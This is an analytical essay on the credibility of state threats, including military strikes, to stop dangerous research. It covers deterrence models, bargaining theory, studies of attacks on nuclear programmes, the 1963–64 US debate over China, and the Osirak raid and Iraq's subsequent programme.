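# When is state enforcement against dangerous research credible, including by military action?

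## What makes a threat to stop research credible?

Governments sometimes use the law, economic pressure or force to stop scientific and technical work that they judge too dangerous. At home they license laboratories, inspect them and prosecute people who break the rules. Abroad they have imposed sanctions, sent inspectors, sabotaged equipment and bombed buildings. Most of the international cases involve nuclear weapons programmes, and a smaller number involve biological weapons. Some people who want to restrict AI development now cite these cases as a precedent.

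Police rarely have to convince anyone that they would raid an unlicensed laboratory, but a government often has to convince others that it would bomb a foreign reactor. The police have jurisdiction over the laboratory's owner, a court can order the place shut, and nobody inside could hold off the state for long. A government that bombs a foreign reactor usually has no such authority over its owner. Its force is also seldom overwhelming, because the owner may have air defences, missiles and allies, and may be free to start rebuilding the next day.

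Whether the owner of a programme believes a threat is a separate question from whether carrying it out would stop the research. An owner who is quite sure that the bombers will come can respond by moving the programme deeper underground, and a raid that nobody expected can wreck a reactor.

### Threats and the promises inside them

A threat is credible if its target expects the enforcer to carry it out if the target does not comply. Deterrence means threatening someone so that they do not start an activity, such as building an enrichment plant. Compellence means threatening someone so that they stop or undo an activity already under way, such as by dismantling a running plant, and it is generally harder. Threats often fail even when the enforcer is militarily stronger. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) collects estimates of how often they succeed. Different counts put the success rate of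 threats by the United States at 18, 29 or 31%, and the rate for stronger states in general is 36% when they try to compel.

Deterrence can work by denial, which makes the activity fail, or by punishment, which does the actor more harm than the activity is worth. Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* gives Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, as an example of denial. Its example of punishment is the American warning to Iraq in October 1994 of a "horrendous price" for a second move on Kuwait. Enforcement against research often combines the two. Bombing a centrifuge hall denies the owner enriched uranium, and it also kills people and destroys things that the owner values for other reasons.

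Every such threat includes a promise that a target that complies will not be punished anyway. The literature calls this promise assurance. Fuhrmann lists it as the third requirement of deterrence, after the ability to hurt or frustrate the target and some chance of doing so. He takes the point from the economist Thomas Schelling. "One more step and I shoot" deters people only if they believe they won't be shot if they stop.

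When threats fail, a state may attack. A preemptive attack is meant to forestall an enemy attack that the attacker believes is imminent, while a preventive attack is meant to stop a danger that may arise later. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) takes Israel's opening of the Six-Day War in 1967 as the standard case of preemption, and calls Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor in Iraq a classic preventive attack. Attacks on research are almost always preventive, since the research is usually years away from producing a usable weapon.

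### From uranium to a bomb

The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% of the useful isotope, U-235. Enrichment raises that share, typically by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in long chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5% U-235. Highly enriched uranium has at least 20%, and weapons typically use about 90%. The later steps are easier, so a plant that has reached 20% has done roughly nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed to reach 90%. Plutonium is made in reactors, where the common uranium isotope, U-238, absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium chemically.

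Both routes are dual-use, meaning they can serve peaceful or harmful purposes. According to Fuhrmann, Yugoslavia had reactors and a small reprocessing facility at a research institute near Belgrade by 1966, and in 1977 one of its generals warned that an attack on the country would push it to build a bomb. To keep civilian material from being used for weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, a system of inspections and accounting. Its inspectors measure the material at declared sites, install seals and cameras, and compare their findings with the owner's reports. Safeguards give warning that material is missing, but they cannot stop a government from taking it, and they are weakest at sites the government never declared.

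### The owner's choice

A simple illustrative model, with numbers not drawn from any real programme, shows how detection, resolve and assurance interact. Let B be the programme's value to its owner, d the chance that the enforcer detects the work, r the chance that the enforcer then acts, and s the chance that its action ends the programme. Let L be the added loss that the action inflicts, for instance in lives, industry or trade, and a the chance that the owner suffers L even after stopping. All of these are the owner's estimates, which may be badly wrong.

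An owner who continues expects B − d·r·(s·B + L). An owner who stops gives up B and still expects to lose a·L. Stopping is the better choice when

d·r·(s·B + L) − a·L > B.

With B = 100, L = 150 and d = 0.8, the results look like this:

| The owner believes that | r | s | a | Left side | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the enforcer will probably act, and will spare it if it stops | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 158.4 | stops |
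| the enforcer will probably act, and may well punish it anyway | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 83.4 | continues |
| the enforcer is probably bluffing | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 52.8 | continues |
| the enforcer will probably act, but cannot end the programme | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 108.0 | stops |
| the enforcer could surely end the programme, but is probably bluffing | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 60.0 | continues |

The threat of an attack with no chance of ending the programme can still persuade an owner to stop, because the added loss alone outweighs what the programme is worth. But even an attack certain to end the programme won't persuade an owner who thinks it has only a 30% chance of happening. Since an attack can be effective without the owner having expected it, a successful raid is weak evidence of whether anyone believed the threat beforehand.

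In this model, denial alone is never enough to deter. If L is zero, the left side cannot exceed B, however effective the bombing, so an owner with nothing else to lose may as well try. But real programmes take money and years of skilled work, which the model leaves out, and denial deters by threatening to waste them.

The value of a deserves more attention than it usually gets. Pauly argues that coercers face an "assurance dilemma", in which making a threat more believable tends to make their promise of restraint less believable. In the model, a show of resolve that raises r from 0.9 to 1 adds 17.6 to the left side, but this gain disappears if it also raises a by 0.12.

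Heavier punishment has the same problem. Each extra unit of L strengthens the case for stopping by d·r, here 0.72, but weakens it by a. An owner who puts a at 0.5 will still give in to a severe enough threat, but L has to rise above 225, which is 1.5 times the value in the table. If a is higher than 0.72, a harsher threat makes stopping less attractive. Making the penalty more certain avoids this problem as long as a doesn't change, and research on ordinary crime also finds that certainty deters more than severity.

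Enforcers sometimes punish a target that has complied because they wanted a war all along and used the demand as cover. Pauly also describes enforcers who mean what they promise but may have several demands backed by the same punishment, so a target that gives way on one can still be punished over another. Schelling noticed this problem at home, where his children defied him once they saw that he was "mad already". In September 2023 Iran released five American detainees in exchange for access to $6 billion of its own frozen money. Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel before Iran had drawn on any of it, and the United States had the money frozen again.

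A promise can also fail because a legislature or an ally can punish the target independently. A concession can itself incriminate a government, because opening secret laboratories to inspectors may reveal more than they suspected and lead them to judge it more harshly. As one remedy, Pauly proposes showing the target how much the enforcer already knows, so that confessing reveals little more.

### The enforcer's choice

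The owner's estimate of r depends on what it thinks the enforcer would find worth doing. Suppose that the enforcer acts if

q·s·V > C,

where q is its confidence that the danger is real, V the harm that a successful action would avert, and C the cost of acting, including retaliation. With V = 200, s = 0.7 and C = 100, an enforcer that is certain of the danger (q = 1) gets 140 on the left and acts. At q = 0.6 it gets 84 and holds back. The switch comes at a confidence of about 71%.

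RAND's similar analysis reduces the decision to strike first to two variables, the certainty of the threat and the advantage of striking now over waiting, and gives significant weight to political harm. In October 1973, Israel had strong military reasons to strike Egypt first but decided against it because the political harm seemed to outweigh them.

An owner can lower r without disputing anyone's resolve by burying its plant to reduce s, building missiles or finding allies to raise C, and keeping its purposes ambiguous to reduce q. Owners of AI projects have similar options. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller sorts the ways to avert attacks on such projects into denial, punishment and reassurance. He stresses that leaders will act on what they believe about the technology, whether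 or not they are right.

A very large V makes the enforcer willing to act at low confidence. If it puts the harm at 1,000 instead of 200, it acts at any confidence above about 14%. At that threshold, even an enforcer that judges the odds correctly would attack the wrong target about six times in seven. These false alarms, in which the target was not doing what the enforcer believed, also damage assurance. Other governments would see that the victim was attacked despite staying away from forbidden research, and would raise their own estimates of a.

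### Why a good bargain can fail

Attacks harm both sides, and the political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that under very broad conditions some deal exists that both governments would prefer to fighting. He found essentially two reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach it. The first is that governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. The second is a commitment problem, in which each government can see that the other would have an incentive to break the deal later.

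The second answer bears on research expected to increase a state's future power. Suppose, again for illustration, that two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and that each values next year's share at 90% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. One state is working on a new weapon. It would win a war today with probability 0.3, and from next year, with the weapon, with probability 0.6. Fighting a war would leave its rival worse off by 2, whoever won.

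If the rival fights now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. A permanent split that gave the rival 60% would be worth 6 to it and 4 to the rising state, which could expect at most 3 from a war, so both would do better with the split. But once the weapon exists, the rival can expect only 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 from a war, and the rising state can demand more until the rival is left with 2. Even if the rising state gave up everything in the first year, the rival would get only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, well short of 5, so it attacks now. Fearon gives the general condition as δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where δ is the weight on next year, p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and c is the rival's cost of war. The example meets this condition, since the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.02.

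In this account, neither state misreads the other, and the rising state need not be planning an attack. Its rival fears the peace it would have to accept later, once the rising state is stronger. To avoid war, where that is possible, the rising state has to limit its new strength in a way it cannot quickly reverse. Dismantling centrifuges in front of inspectors is an attempt to do this.

However, giving up a source of strength creates a commitment problem on the other side. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to Stalin in 1939, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the refusal led to war. A state that hands over its nuclear programme also fears further demands, in addition to the more immediate fear of punishment, which is *a* in the model.

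It is less clear how often the problem is decisive. Fearon, in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, notes that before the 2003 Iraq war, the belief that nuclear deals with Saddam Hussein were unenforceable worked against a negotiated solution. He also points out that long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements, which would be odd if this kind of mistrust always prevented them.

### Does past firmness make later threats believable?

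Leaders often justify the use of force by saying that others are watching. The classic treatment of this idea is Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*. Nobody doubted that Britain would defend its own beaches in 1940, but a threat to fight somewhere far away can easily sound like a bluff, so the state making it has to find a way to persuade others. In the Cold War theory that grew out of Schelling's work, a record of keeping commitments is one way to do this, and backing down anywhere invites challenges elsewhere. A threat to bomb another country's laboratories is clearly open to the same doubt, so it matters a good deal whether such a record helps.

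Press (2001) tested the idea in American and British archives on the Berlin and Cuba crises of 1958 to 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and then backed down, but Western officials took its threats more seriously as time went on, judging them by the power and interests behind them. These officials worried constantly about their own reputation but paid little attention to Moscow's. Press found the same pattern in 1930s Germany, whose leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it shifted. Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics*, studied crises before the First World War and concluded that a reputation is not worth fighting for. He draws on psychology to argue that when an adversary backs down, leaders tend to attribute it to circumstances rather than weak will.

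The best statistical evidence on the other side comes from *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015), which used a record of 2,332 militarised incidents between states from 1816 to 2001. A state that had yielded without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for a decade, even after adjusting for how many disputes each state got into. The increase was about 60% when the challenger to whom the state had yielded was excluded, so bystanders seem to draw conclusions too. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely. Yielding over other issues had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, which could be due to chance.

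Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also plausibly explain why the archives look so different. They argue that an opponent's past behaviour shapes what leaders think it cares about before a crisis starts. Argentina's rulers, for example, concluded from Britain's earlier retreats from its colonies that it would not fight for the Falkland Islands, and invaded in 1982. Once a crisis is under way, leaders talk about interests and troop movements, and they already take the earlier inference for granted. If this is right, a record of enforcement should do more to discourage new programmes than to end existing ones.

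The effect of subject matter suggests that a threat's credibility depends most on how the enforcer has treated other research programmes, and less on its general toughness. This is an extrapolation, because border disputes and arms programmes differ in many ways. The nuclear record also has too few cases for a comparable test. Pauly counts at least twenty-one occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force to uphold the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons.

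Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that the credibility of an enforcer's promise to spare a target that complies depends on the enforcer's power and its reputation for restraint. That reputation can conflict with a reputation for carrying out threats. Pauly recounts that after Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger urged air strikes as a warning to others, even once the United States had secured the crew's release. Other governments could reasonably have concluded that American threats were serious, but also that complying with them might not prevent an attack.

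## When do states attack another country's nuclear programme?

A state with a nuclear programme can try to judge a threat from the short record of who has attacked such programmes before. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions from 1941 to 2007 when a government targeted nuclear sites in a country without nuclear weapons. Most came during a war that had started for other reasons.

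Other governments came close to attacking but held back. Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, in 1967. In the 1970s Soviet officials thought South Africa was about to test a bomb and asked the United States to help them attack one of South Africa's plants, but got no encouragement. In the 1980s the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but her government cancelled it at the last minute.

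### Who attacks

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009; final version 2010) was the first large statistical study of when states attack another country's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann and Kreps tried to collect every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear sites, excluding targets that already had nuclear weapons. They then tested four explanations for why states attacked or considered attacking in these cases but not in others.

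The programme's perceived threat mattered most. Governments were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, a country with which they had a history of violent conflict. Highly authoritarian states were also at greater risk than democracies. Fuhrmann and Kreps found little evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred governments, although earlier writers had argued that it did.

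Iran's treatment of Iraq fits the main result. In 1977 Israeli officials proposed a joint strike on Iraq's nuclear sites, but the Iranian government wasn't interested. Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980, and within days Iranian jets attacked the Osirak reactor on their way home from another raid. The war may not fully explain the change, because a revolution had changed Iran's government in the meantime. The war also meant that the attack added little effort or risk, since the jets were already flying and the two countries were already bombing each other. A history of violence may therefore predict attacks partly because it goes with less added effort and risk, as well as with greater fear.

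A 2020 rerun of the original data and code for *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* gave the same estimate for violent conflict, according to FORRT's catalogue of attempts to repeat published research, so the estimate is at least free of arithmetical error. The coefficient is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 and a p-value of .005. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. The rerun did not check whether the result holds under other reasonable ways of setting up the analysis.

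The evidence that retaliation matters little is weaker. With a standard error of about 1, a coefficient has to reach about 2 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so the analysis could easily miss a real effect of moderate size. The cases also overlap. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr several times during a single war, and the United States attacked Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991, 1993 and 1998. Fuhrmann describes only two raids as bolts from the blue, both by Israel, and only one is within the dataset's years.

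A country's ability to hit back probably also has two opposing effects on its risk of being attacked. A state with a strong army can do more damage to an attacker, but its neighbours have more reason to fear it getting a bomb. If the two effects roughly cancel out, a statistical test will show no effect, even though leaders worry about retaliation every time.

Counting near-attacks as cases can also understate how much fear of the consequences restrains governments. A government that planned an attack and then dropped it out of such fear is still recorded as having seriously considered one. Fuhrmann's examples suggest that this happens. Indian officials held back from attacking Kahuta partly because they expected international condemnation. In 2007 President George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback", although he considered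 the mission militarily easy. Israel then bombed the reactor itself.

The data also have a selection effect that reanalysis cannot fully remove. Governments that were sure they would be bombed may never have started a programme, or may have given it up before anyone planned an attack. The most credible threats would then be missing from the record. The study is therefore more useful for predicting which programmes a government will consider attacking than for predicting which threats it will carry out.

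### Whether the attacks bought time

In a companion study, *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) studied whether 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 delayed the target's progress towards a bomb. The peacetime attacks did, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because they often missed, either through operational failure or because the attackers didn't know where the important sites were.

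The Allied campaign against heavy water in Norway was the first of these wartime efforts. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and German scientists wanted to use it to slow neutrons in a reactor. Their only source was the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway. According to Fuhrmann, British commandos tried to attack the plant in 1942 but failed. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it, which set production back by a few months. In 1944 the Germans tried to move the heavy water and related equipment out of Norway, and saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

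The Allies needed repeated attacks over more than a year to deal with one plant that had no substitute. Credibility hardly mattered, because they were already fighting Germany and would have kept fighting even if it had given up nuclear research. So they had no use for a threat and could not promise restraint in return.

Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the attacks that delayed a programme came well before the danger was imminent, when international law gives an attacker the least justification. In the enforcer's condition from the previous section, q·s·V > C, the chance of success s is highest early on, when confidence q in the danger is low and condemnation raises C. Waiting for proof makes an attack easier to justify but may leave the enforcer little to gain from it.

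### Why the United States did not bomb China

In 1963 and 1964, American officials debated whether to attack China's nuclear programme. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstruct the debate from declassified files in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. Mao Zedong had authorised a full-scale programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. The programme alarmed President John F. Kennedy. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s".

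In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to coerce China into signing a treaty banning nuclear tests. The options ranged from propaganda, sabotage and blockade to air attacks on the nuclear sites and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But in the covering memo, General Curtis LeMay called overt force "unrealistic". He warned that China might sign under pressure and then break the treaty, and that an American attack could bring retaliation and escalation. He thought the odds of success would be much better if the Soviet Union took part or at least approved.

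Kennedy therefore approached the Soviet Union. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963 but made no progress. In July Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He played down his quarrel with China and said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". Burr and Richelson think it would have been too politically damaging for him to discuss an attack on a fellow communist country, however bad relations had become.

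Planning continued without him. When Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids that September, Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach sites so far inland without being shot down. He did not want another plan based on hope, like the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for a conventional bombing campaign, but it needed so many flights that they suggested also considering a nuclear attack.

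Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, concluded in October 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could destroy China and China could not do the same in return. In April 1964 he finished a second study, on attacking China's nuclear facilities. He noted that American intelligence might not know all the targets. A successful attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground behind better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and much of the world would blame the United States.

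He was right about the intelligence. American analysts expected a plutonium bomb and focused on a suspected reactor at Baotou. But the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson said might be impossible to complete, had produced highly enriched uranium by mid-January 1964. A commando raid on Baotou alone would have left the source of the bomb's uranium intact.

By then Lyndon Johnson had succeeded Kennedy as president. On 15 September 1964 his top advisers decided they would rather let China test than launch an unprovoked attack alone, and he agreed. They left open striking the sites if war broke out, and acting jointly with the Soviet Union. Ten days later Bundy sounded out Dobrynin again. The ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance for either of their countries. China tested its first device on 16 October.

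Burr and Richelson put most weight on the president's aversion to any confrontation with China, which also shaped his conduct of the Vietnam War. The Soviet refusal, Robert Johnson's studies and the coming election were further reasons not to attack. Fear of retaliation and condemnation recurs throughout the debate, though it shows up only weakly in the statistics.

The American government never clearly threatened to attack China's nuclear programme, so the episode offers little evidence about whether China would have believed such a threat. In September 1964 a senior State Department official, William Bundy, suggested hinting at an attack in a speech. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China foil an attack and give it an excuse for building the bomb. Prebeck (1993), in *Preventive Attack in the 1990s?*, sees this as a general weakness of preventive attacks, because they usually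 depend on surprise, and the secrecy needed for surprise all but rules out a negotiated settlement. A government that threatens an attack as a deterrent may therefore make that attack less likely to succeed.

Chinese and Soviet troops were fighting on the border in 1969, and in August, according to Burr and Richelson, Moscow threatened action against China's nuclear capability. Soviet soundings about an attack came to nothing, and it is unclear how serious they were. China had had the bomb for almost five years, so an attack would have been far more dangerous than in 1964, when Soviet officials had dismissed the subject. Their interest seems to have followed the fighting more than the state of the Chinese programme, as Fuhrmann and Kreps would lead one to expect. The border conflict may also have motivated the threat as much as China's nuclear weapons did.

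### The size of the danger, or the person in office

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, explain preventive war by the size of the expected shift in power and by uncertainty about whether it is coming. In Fearon's account, a state's power can grow without any decision on its part, but Debs and Monteiro point out that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to build weapons. If rivals can see that decision and would go to war over it, the state will not make it, and peace holds. War becomes a risk when a state might be able to hide its programme. The state may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rivals find out, and rivals who know this may attack without conclusive evidence.

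A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the weapon would do the enforcer 200 units of harm, and a strike would do it 50 but always succeed. The weapon is worth 100 units to the owner, the programme costs 15, and a strike would do the owner another 40 units of harm. If the owner builds, the enforcer finds proof half the time and then always strikes.

If the enforcer never struck without proof, the owner would have an expected gain from building of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 40 − 15 = 15. If it always struck, even without proof, the owner would have no reason to build, and the enforcer would then have no reason to strike. Neither side can therefore settle on a fixed policy. In the stable outcome, the owner builds 40% of the time, and an enforcer that has found no proof strikes half the time. Three-quarters of those strikes hit a country with no programme. If a strike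 lowers the enforcer's payoff by only 20, the share rises to nine-tenths, because the enforcer will act on a much weaker suspicion.

If detection were perfect, the owner would never build, because a strike would be certain. But if the weapon would do the enforcer less than 50 units of harm, the enforcer would not strike even with proof, so the owner could build openly. On this view, threats are most believable when the shift in power would be large and visible, and in those cases the enforcer does not have to carry them out. Attacks tend to happen when evidence is poor, and some will be responses to false alarms.

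Debs and Monteiro apply the theory to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. The political scientist William Spaniel objects that imperfect information cannot explain that war, because Saddam Hussein took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting began.

China poses another problem for the theory. American officials knew about the programme for years and could photograph the tower at the test site, yet the United States neither deterred China nor attacked it. The theory can explain this if the shift in power was too small to justify a war, as Robert Johnson believed. Kennedy considered much the same programme and thought the shift would be intolerable. When people in one government disagree that much about the size of the danger, whether it attacks depends partly on which of them has the power to decide.

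In *All Options on the Table*, Whitlark argues that leaders' own beliefs about nuclear weapons influence whether they choose preventive force more than institutions or the balance of power do. She tests this on American and Israeli decisions about five countries' programmes, using what leaders said and wrote earlier so that she doesn't infer their beliefs from the decisions themselves. For Kennedy, Whitlark (2022) starts with his student thesis on Britain's failure to prepare for the Second World War. She concludes that he was likely to consider an attack because he worried about the spread of nuclear weapons in general and doubted that the United States could deter a nuclear-armed China. A review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2018) contrasts him with Lyndon Johnson, whose optimism seems to have led him to rule out an attack.

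Comparing Kennedy with Johnson is useful because the programme stayed the same and Bundy, who was drawn to the use of force, advised both men. But Johnson took office after Khrushchev had refused to help, and the studies arguing against an attack reached the White House during his presidency. He also approved a new approach to Moscow that could have led to a joint strike, so he had not ruled out force completely. Kennedy never had to make the final decision, and Burr and Richelson say that nobody can know what he would have done. The evidence is therefore better at explaining who wanted to discuss an attack than at showing who would have ordered one.

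If Debs and Monteiro are right, the owner of a nuclear programme should ask how much its weapon would weaken the enforcer, how much a war would cost, and how much of the programme the enforcer can see. A new president should make little difference unless the change affects those things. If Whitlark is right, the same threat can become more or less serious when a new leader takes office, so the owner has a reason to study what that leader wrote years earlier. The owner may also wait for the next election, which makes it hard for a democracy to maintain a credible threat over the ten or twenty years that a nuclear programme can take.

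## Did bombing reactors in Iraq and Syria stop the bomb?

Israel has twice destroyed another country's unfinished reactor in a surprise raid. After the first, on Osirak in 1981, Iraq began a much larger nuclear programme in secret. After the second, on Al Kibar in 2007, Syria apparently never tried again. Neither country got a bomb, and supporters of preventive attack often count both raids as successes. Whether the raids prevented a bomb depends on what Iraq and Syria would have done without them.

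### A reactor from France

Iraq already had a small Soviet research reactor when it began negotiating with France for another reactor in late 1974. It asked for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to the political scientist Dan Reiter in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. France instead agreed to sell a research reactor that sat in a pool of ordinary water and was much worse at making plutonium. French technicians were to stay on site until 1989, and the IAEA was to inspect the reactor. The fuel was the weak point, because it could be used in a weapon. A safer fuel enriched to 7% was not yet commercially available, so in 1980 France delivered about 12 kg of uranium enriched to 93%.

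In 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly described the purchase of the Osirak reactor as the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) draws on records of his private meetings that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion. In March 1979 he told senior officials that a nuclear weapon would stop Israel from using its own to halt a long conventional war over the land it had taken in 1967. These records leave little doubt that he wanted a bomb before the raid. They are weaker evidence that he planned to use Osirak to make one, because at that meeting he proposed getting the weapon from "our Soviet friends".

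### Pressure, sabotage and the raid

Israel first asked France to cancel its sale of the Osirak reactor to Iraq. When France refused, Israel leaked alarming stories about the reactor to the press and hinted at "other actions", as Bennett Ramberg recounts in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. On 6 April 1979 explosions hit the French warehouse where the reactor core was waiting for shipment. Bombs also went off at the offices of French and Italian suppliers, and assassins killed three people working on the project, but it went ahead. Ramberg treats the killings as Israeli work, while Reiter says only that Israel may have been behind them.

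Most of this pressure was on the suppliers. France could have stopped the project by withholding the reactor, but it would have lost a valuable contract, and it believed its own controls would prevent misuse.

Prime Minister Menachem Begin raised the idea of an air strike with his security cabinet in October 1980. His deputy, the head of military intelligence and others doubted that Iraq could build a weapon and feared the political consequences, but Begin overrode them. In a later statement, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration*, the government said the reactor would probably have started up in July or September 1981. It argued that bombing the reactor after that would have spread radioactive material, so waiting for better evidence would have meant giving up the option of a strike.

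On 7 June 1981 eight F-16s destroyed the reactor in under two minutes. They and their escorts flew almost the whole 2,000 km mission over hostile territory, close to the limit of their fuel (Eisenstadt 2004, *The Challenges of U.S. Preventive Military Action*). The attack killed at least ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was at war with Iran and in no position to retaliate.

Saddam seems to have expected the Israeli attack. That October he explained to his advisers why it had been expected, according to the summary of the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Senior Advisors Following the Israeli Attack* (1981). He may have exaggerated his foresight because his air defences had failed. But Iran had bombed the same site nine months before Israel did, and Israel had been fairly open about its hostility to the project. If Saddam did take the threat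 seriously, it still didn't persuade him to give up the reactor.

### Iraq goes underground

In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist the regime had detained, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement under which Iraq had renounced nuclear weapons. Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere.

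Iraq first tried to replace the reactor, but France would not rebuild it. In 1985 Iraq began a secret project to build its own reactor, which never got beyond theoretical studies. Iraq put most of its effort into uranium enrichment. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997) reconstructs that work from Iraqi documents, interviews and Albright's own part in the inspections.

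Iraq's main method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic separation. A machine gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them through a magnetic field, where the lighter U-235 curves more tightly than U-238 and lands in a different collector. The United States had used the method for the Hiroshima bomb and later declassified much of it. It is slow and expensive, but Iraq could build most of the equipment itself, and export controls did not cover the main parts. In 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build a plant at Al Tarmiya that was meant to produce 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. It also began work on centrifuges that year, but progress was slow until German engineers brought secret designs to Baghdad in 1988.

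Reiter gives the most widely quoted figures for the programme's growth. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, found a similar increase in staff.

| | Around the time of the raid | By January 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 400 scientists (Reiter); no more than several hundred in the new enrichment office in 1982 (Iraq Survey Group) | 7,000 scientists (Reiter); several thousand personnel (Iraq Survey Group) |
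| Money | $400 million (Reiter) | $10 billion (Reiter); over $1 billion for enrichment (Albright) |
| Main route | plutonium from an imported reactor | uranium enriched at secret plants in Iraq |
| Outside oversight | French technicians and IAEA inspectors | none at the secret sites |
| Highly enriched uranium made in Iraq | none | about 7 grams (Albright) |

The $10 billion figure is somewhat uncertain. Enrichment was the largest part of the work, but Albright's figure for its cost, which is a lower bound, would leave much of the $10 billion to be explained by other work. The staff numbers are more reliable, although they may not cover the same kinds of people.

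All that work had produced very little bomb material. By January 1991, only eight of the 90 separators planned for Al Tarmiya had been installed. In their best month, those eight made about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4%, roughly a twentieth of the planned output. The centrifuge team had one machine running on a test stand and hoped to have a plant with 1,000 by 1994.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam ordered a crash programme to make one bomb within six months from the highly enriched reactor fuel that Iraq held under IAEA safeguards. This included the fuel France had supplied for Osirak, so the raid had left Iraq's quickest route to a weapon intact. The programme was several months behind schedule when American-led forces began bombing Iraq in January 1991, and Albright thinks Iraq was unlikely to have had a device before the summer or end of that year. The bombers missed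 the main centrifuge research site because they did not know about it. Inspectors sent after the war found and dismantled much of what was left.

Iraq's building plans are probably the best evidence that the raid made the threat of another credible. Iraq built a duplicate of its Al Tarmiya plant 200 km from Baghdad so that one might survive if an enemy found the other, and it buried Al Tarmiya's power lines to hide how much electricity the site used. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their factories. The threat changed where and how Iraq worked, but did not persuade it to stop.

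### Would Iraq have got there sooner without the raid?

Defenders of the raid say that it closed Iraq's plutonium route to a bomb and forced it onto a harder one. Jeremy Tamsett, who Reiter thinks argues this case best, points out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Ephraim Kam, an Israeli strategic analyst quoted by Israel National News, thought that without the raid Iraq would probably have had a weapon before it invaded Kuwait, and that the United States might then not have fought to reverse the invasion.

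This depends heavily on how much plutonium Osirak could have made. Iraqi scientists estimated 2 kg a year at most, the French about 4 and the Israelis about 8, while the CIA expected only about 1. Even a sophisticated bomb needs around 5 kg. On these figures, Iraq would have needed between seven or eight months and five years to make enough plutonium for its first bomb, if nobody interfered. Tamsett's estimate of 25 kg a year is far higher than all of these.

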